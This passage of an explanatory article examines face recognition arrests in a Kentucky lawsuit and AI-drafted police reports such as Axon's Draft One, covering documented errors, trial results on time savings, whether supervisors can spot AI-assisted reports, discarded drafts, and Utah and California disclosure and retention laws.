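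The article mainly covers *Osorio v. Kilmer*, a Kentucky case about a man arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit proceed and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused at this stage to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law.

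The ruling is early, and the detective denies wrongdoing. According to the complaint, his department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads, so such a policy evidently needs someone to enforce it. The judge saw good reason to think nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

### Is corroboration a better test than review?

For arrests, requiring corroboration of a face recognition match comes much closer to assistive use than requiring human review. A human reviewer judges whether the software is right about two images, while corroboration requires other evidence connecting the suspect to the crime. The rest of the case then affects the decision, so the same match can lead to an arrest if the suspect's phone was at the crime scene and to no arrest if it was five hours away.

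Outsiders can also check corroboration more easily than they can check an examiner's review. A defence lawyer can examine a phone record but can't tell from an examiner's signature how carefully the examiner looked.

The extra evidence has to be something police probably would not have found if the software had picked the wrong person. Matching height and hair colour add little, because a lookalike is likely to share them. Living in the same city adds little if the database contains mainly local people. Finding a stolen watch in the suspect's house would add a great deal.

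If a match alone can't justify an arrest, police who have a clear video of a robber and no other evidence can't arrest the person it matches, even when the match is correct. They can still investigate him by asking where he was or looking for witnesses who know him, but some guilty people will escape. The rule still seems worth having while nobody knows how many matches are false.

It is still worth having a trained examiner review matches before police investigate, because rejecting a poor match can spare an innocent person an investigation, which can be frightening even without an arrest. A minimum accuracy standard for the software, like the one in a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, can also reduce false matches, but software that meets the standard still can't identify a culprit who isn't in the database.

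Police should also have to tell the judge about evidence against the match. A detective who needs only one supporting fact may find one for almost anybody, and the warrant application could include that fact but leave out a number plate search that found no trace of the suspect's car.

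## Police reports written by AI

A warrant application usually relies on police reports, and in some American departments software now writes the first draft. The best-known tool is Draft One, launched in 2024 by Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) found that a small but growing number of departments in Michigan use AI to draft reports.

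Turning a recording into a police report requires more than the clerical work of transcribing a hearing, because the report must state what happened as well as what people said. People who weren't there use the report to decide whom to charge and whom to hold in jail.

### From recording to report

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, investigated Draft One in 2025 using police records and Axon's manuals. It describes the process roughly like this:

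1. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera. It doesn't process the video.
2. A version of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative, with bracketed placeholders where the officer might add an observation.
3. The officer fills in or deletes the placeholders and corrects mistakes.
4. She signs a statement that she has reviewed the report and made it consistent with her recollection.
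5. She copies the text into the police report. When she closes the window, the draft disappears.

The software works only from the audio, so it can't describe a bruise, a clenched fist or a man nodding. If the officer deletes a placeholder instead of filling it in, the report will lack that detail.

Background audio can also cause errors. In Heber City, Utah, the software picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and drafted a report stating that an officer had turned into a frog, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). Anyone reading that draft would notice the mistake, but a plausible error is more dangerous because it is easier to miss. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, described a draft that placed an officer at a scene where he hadn't been, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*.

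The EFF also worries that the AI could misinterpret a person who says "yeah" only to show that he is listening. The draft might report a confession if the officer was describing an assault, or consent if she was asking to search his car.

### Ferguson's argument and the reply

*Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, by the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (2025), starts from the fact that a police report is often the only official record of an incident. Prosecutors use it to choose charges, judges may rely on it to decide whether police had grounds for an arrest or whether to detain someone, and defence lawyers use it to advise clients on pleas. Most American criminal cases end in a plea, so the officer may never have to answer questions about the report in court.

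American courts decide whether police had reasonable suspicion or probable cause largely from the facts that officers have written down. Ferguson argues that if a language model writes the account, these decisions will rest on "generative suspicion" instead of the officer's own account.

This could matter under the *O'Hara* rule that the grounds for an arrest must be in the officer's own mind. A microphone can pick up a remark the officer never heard. If the draft includes the remark and she leaves it in, the report will suggest that she acted on it.

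The report can also change what the officer remembers. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that officers who testify months or years later typically rely on their reports for the details. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, tested how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it. Errors in the report could distort that memory. An officer who was at the incident might resist the errors better than participants who had only read about it, but she may also have attended a dozen similar calls that week, which might make the details harder to keep separate.

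Axon and its customers reply that the officer remains the author. Axon told reporters that an officer must edit, review and approve every report, according to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. A police spokesperson in Boulder, Colorado, told Westword, a Denver newspaper, that each report is still entirely the officer's responsibility. Boulder's police chief said he extended the tool from minor incidents to all cases because prosecutors were impressed with the quality of the reports, according to the US Justice Department's COPS Office.

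This reply is stronger for police officers than for judges who sign AI drafts, because an officer who witnessed the event can compare the draft with her own memory. But that comparison works only if she makes it carefully and before the draft has changed her memory. Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards, including having people actively review the report, and each gave only partial protection.

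The officer's signature therefore establishes who must answer for the report, but it doesn't show whether the account is the officer's own. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, fears hearing an officer testify, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it". He said this in *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a Just Science podcast episode that the Justice Department funded.

### Time saved and time spent checking

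Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, said in the same episode that Axon's marketing claimed Draft One would save 82% of report-writing time. His team tested the claim in a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, giving only some officers in an 85-officer patrol division access to the tool (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024, *No Man's Hand*). They found no significant difference in the time between an officer starting a report and filing it.

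About half of the officers who used the tool nevertheless said it had saved them time. Some of them may have been right, since the tool could have sped up some officers and slowed down others, for an average effect of zero. But a police chief who relies on officers' impressions could easily pay for a tool that saves no time overall.

Results elsewhere are no better for the suppliers. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, partly because reviewing the drafts took up the time saved by generating them, the EFF reported. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) assessed Hertfordshire's trial of AI-written witness statements. According to Adams's summary, the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. In Lafayette, Indiana, officers tested Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in fields such as names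 and addresses. One wrote that a 30-second form now took three minutes because of all the errors. Axon called that version early access, and the Manchester and Hertfordshire trials also tested early products, so newer tools may need fewer corrections.

Anchorage's experience suggests that time savings are an unreliable measure of success, because an officer can save a great deal of time by signing the draft unread. A department that reports a large saving should check whether the drafts have become more accurate or the officers have stopped reading them.

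### Whether supervisors notice

A sergeant usually approves a report after the officer signs it, which adds a second human check. To test this check, Adams and colleagues sent 80 reports from the Manchester trial, 20 of them AI-assisted, to 92 supervisors who had approved reports for an average of about 22 years. The supervisors were not told which reports were AI-assisted, and across 354 evaluations they did no better than chance at guessing.

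The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). The ACLU quotes Adams's estimate that the effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. This is suggestive but not strong evidence. The study used six ratings, and if they were independent, at least one would reach that level by chance about 21% of the time. All six were worse for the AI-assisted reports, which makes chance less likely, but the same supervisors gave all six, so the ratings may not be independent. The overall quality score showed no reliable difference. The accuracy ratings also measured how accurate a report seemed to the supervisors, not how well it matched the footage.

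The approval rate is more worrying. Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from a tool that uses only sound, but approved about 22% of reports in both groups. Their doubts can't protect a defendant if they don't affect whether a report is approved. The ACLU still takes comfort from the ratings, because experienced managers don't seem to be fooled by polished prose.

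### The missing first drafts

These studies leave out how much of the draft the officer changes, which is the most direct measure of her role. Outsiders generally can't measure this for Draft One. The EFF found that it kept neither the original draft nor later versions. The software's logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what she had edited.

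Axon made this choice deliberately. Its product manager for generative AI told a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon official compared the drafts to those an officer writes in a word processor, which nobody expects her to keep.

The comparison between an AI draft and an officer's own discarded sentences is weak. Her discarded sentences show only how she changed her own wording, while an AI draft is an account from another source, which she may have adopted without checking. The duty in England and Wales to list faulty AI drafts for the defence fits this view.

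Some departments can't identify which reports began as AI drafts. Lafayette told the EFF that it had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because each ended with a disclosure that staff could search for. That disclosure is optional in the software, and EFF records show that Frederick, Colorado, the first department to use Draft One, turned off the automatic disclosure. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes other departments doing the same.

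### Prosecutors and legislatures respond

Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, told police in 2024 that they wouldn't accept any narrative produced with AI assistance, but left open the possibility of relying on such reports later. This rule is simple, but it depends on officers admitting that they used AI. If experienced supervisors can't recognise an AI-assisted report, prosecutors probably can't either. Quinn says that prosecutors in most states also don't control which tools the police adopt. Some prosecutors have asked for AI use to be disclosed instead.

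The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since May 2025, requires a disclaimer on any police record that generative AI helped to create. The record's author must also certify that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy. However, an officer could sign the certification after only skimming the AI draft, and the law doesn't require anyone to keep that draft.

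California's SB 524 goes further. It has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* has four main requirements:

- The report must name the AI program and prominently state that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
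- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- It must also keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which footage it processed.

The software's draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer can't treat a mistake in it as something the officer said. The lawyer can still ask why the officer left the mistake in.

The California law covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an officer who types a few notes into a chatbot. Utah's broader definition would cover this. The California law also doesn't specify who may see the stored draft, or what happens to a report that breaks the rules. An earlier version, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have required agencies to keep every draft. Under the final law, an officer who dislikes the first draft can apparently generate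 another and keep only the first draft and the signed report.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made agencies publish which safeguards in their AI report-writing software they required, left unused or let officers switch off. Examples included a minimum amount of editing and obvious errors that the software inserts on purpose. Such errors, a mild form of the planted-error test, would catch an officer who doesn't read the draft at all, but probably not one who skims it. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows that the Senate passed the bill 28–0 and that the House killed it in March by striking its enacting clause.

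State laws like these don't govern federal agents. A federal judge noted in a ruling that an immigration agent had given ChatGPT a sentence and several images and asked it for a "professional narrative" of an encounter. HSToday's *AI Is Not a Witness* reports that the use-of-force reports didn't match the body-camera footage.

### What a kept draft reveals

Footage can show that a report is wrong, but not whether the officer or the software introduced the mistake, or how many other mistakes the officer caught. In a hypothetical example, an auditor compares 100 reports by each of two officers with the footage, and neither officer has added any errors. Any errors the auditor finds therefore came from the software, but the footage cannot show how many others each officer corrected.

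| | Officer Reed | Officer Shaw |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the first AI drafts | 50 | 12 |
| Errors the officer corrected | 40 | 2 |
| Errors left in the signed reports | 10 | 10 |

The two officers look equally careful until the auditor checks the software's drafts and sees that Reed corrected 80% of the errors and Shaw 17%. Reed may work in noisier places, where the software makes more mistakes. Shaw's reports are acceptable only because his drafts were good, and they will get worse if he moves to Reed's district.

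The auditor has to look at which errors the officer corrected, because the amount of editing may not show how well the officer checked the draft. An officer can change "exited the vehicle" to "got out of the car" throughout without checking anything, while changing a single "did" to "did not" may save someone from a false charge. It is also fine for an officer to leave a draft unchanged if it was accurate.

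Keeping the first draft can also help in individual cases. Suppose a signed report says that a man "made a threatening gesture". If those words are in the first draft, the software must have inferred the gesture from the audio, since it never processed the video. If they aren't, the officer probably added them. Either way, the defence lawyer knows what to ask. An officer can also use the draft to show that a false detail came from the software, but can't blame the software for a lie he added himself.

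But even a complete set of drafts can't show what the officer remembered before reading the first one. Ian Adams suggests that officers begin with their own notes, outline or dictation, let the software turn that into prose, and then edit every sentence. If the department kept those notes as well, an outsider could compare the officer's account with the software's. California's law doesn't require departments to keep the notes, because it defines the first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence".
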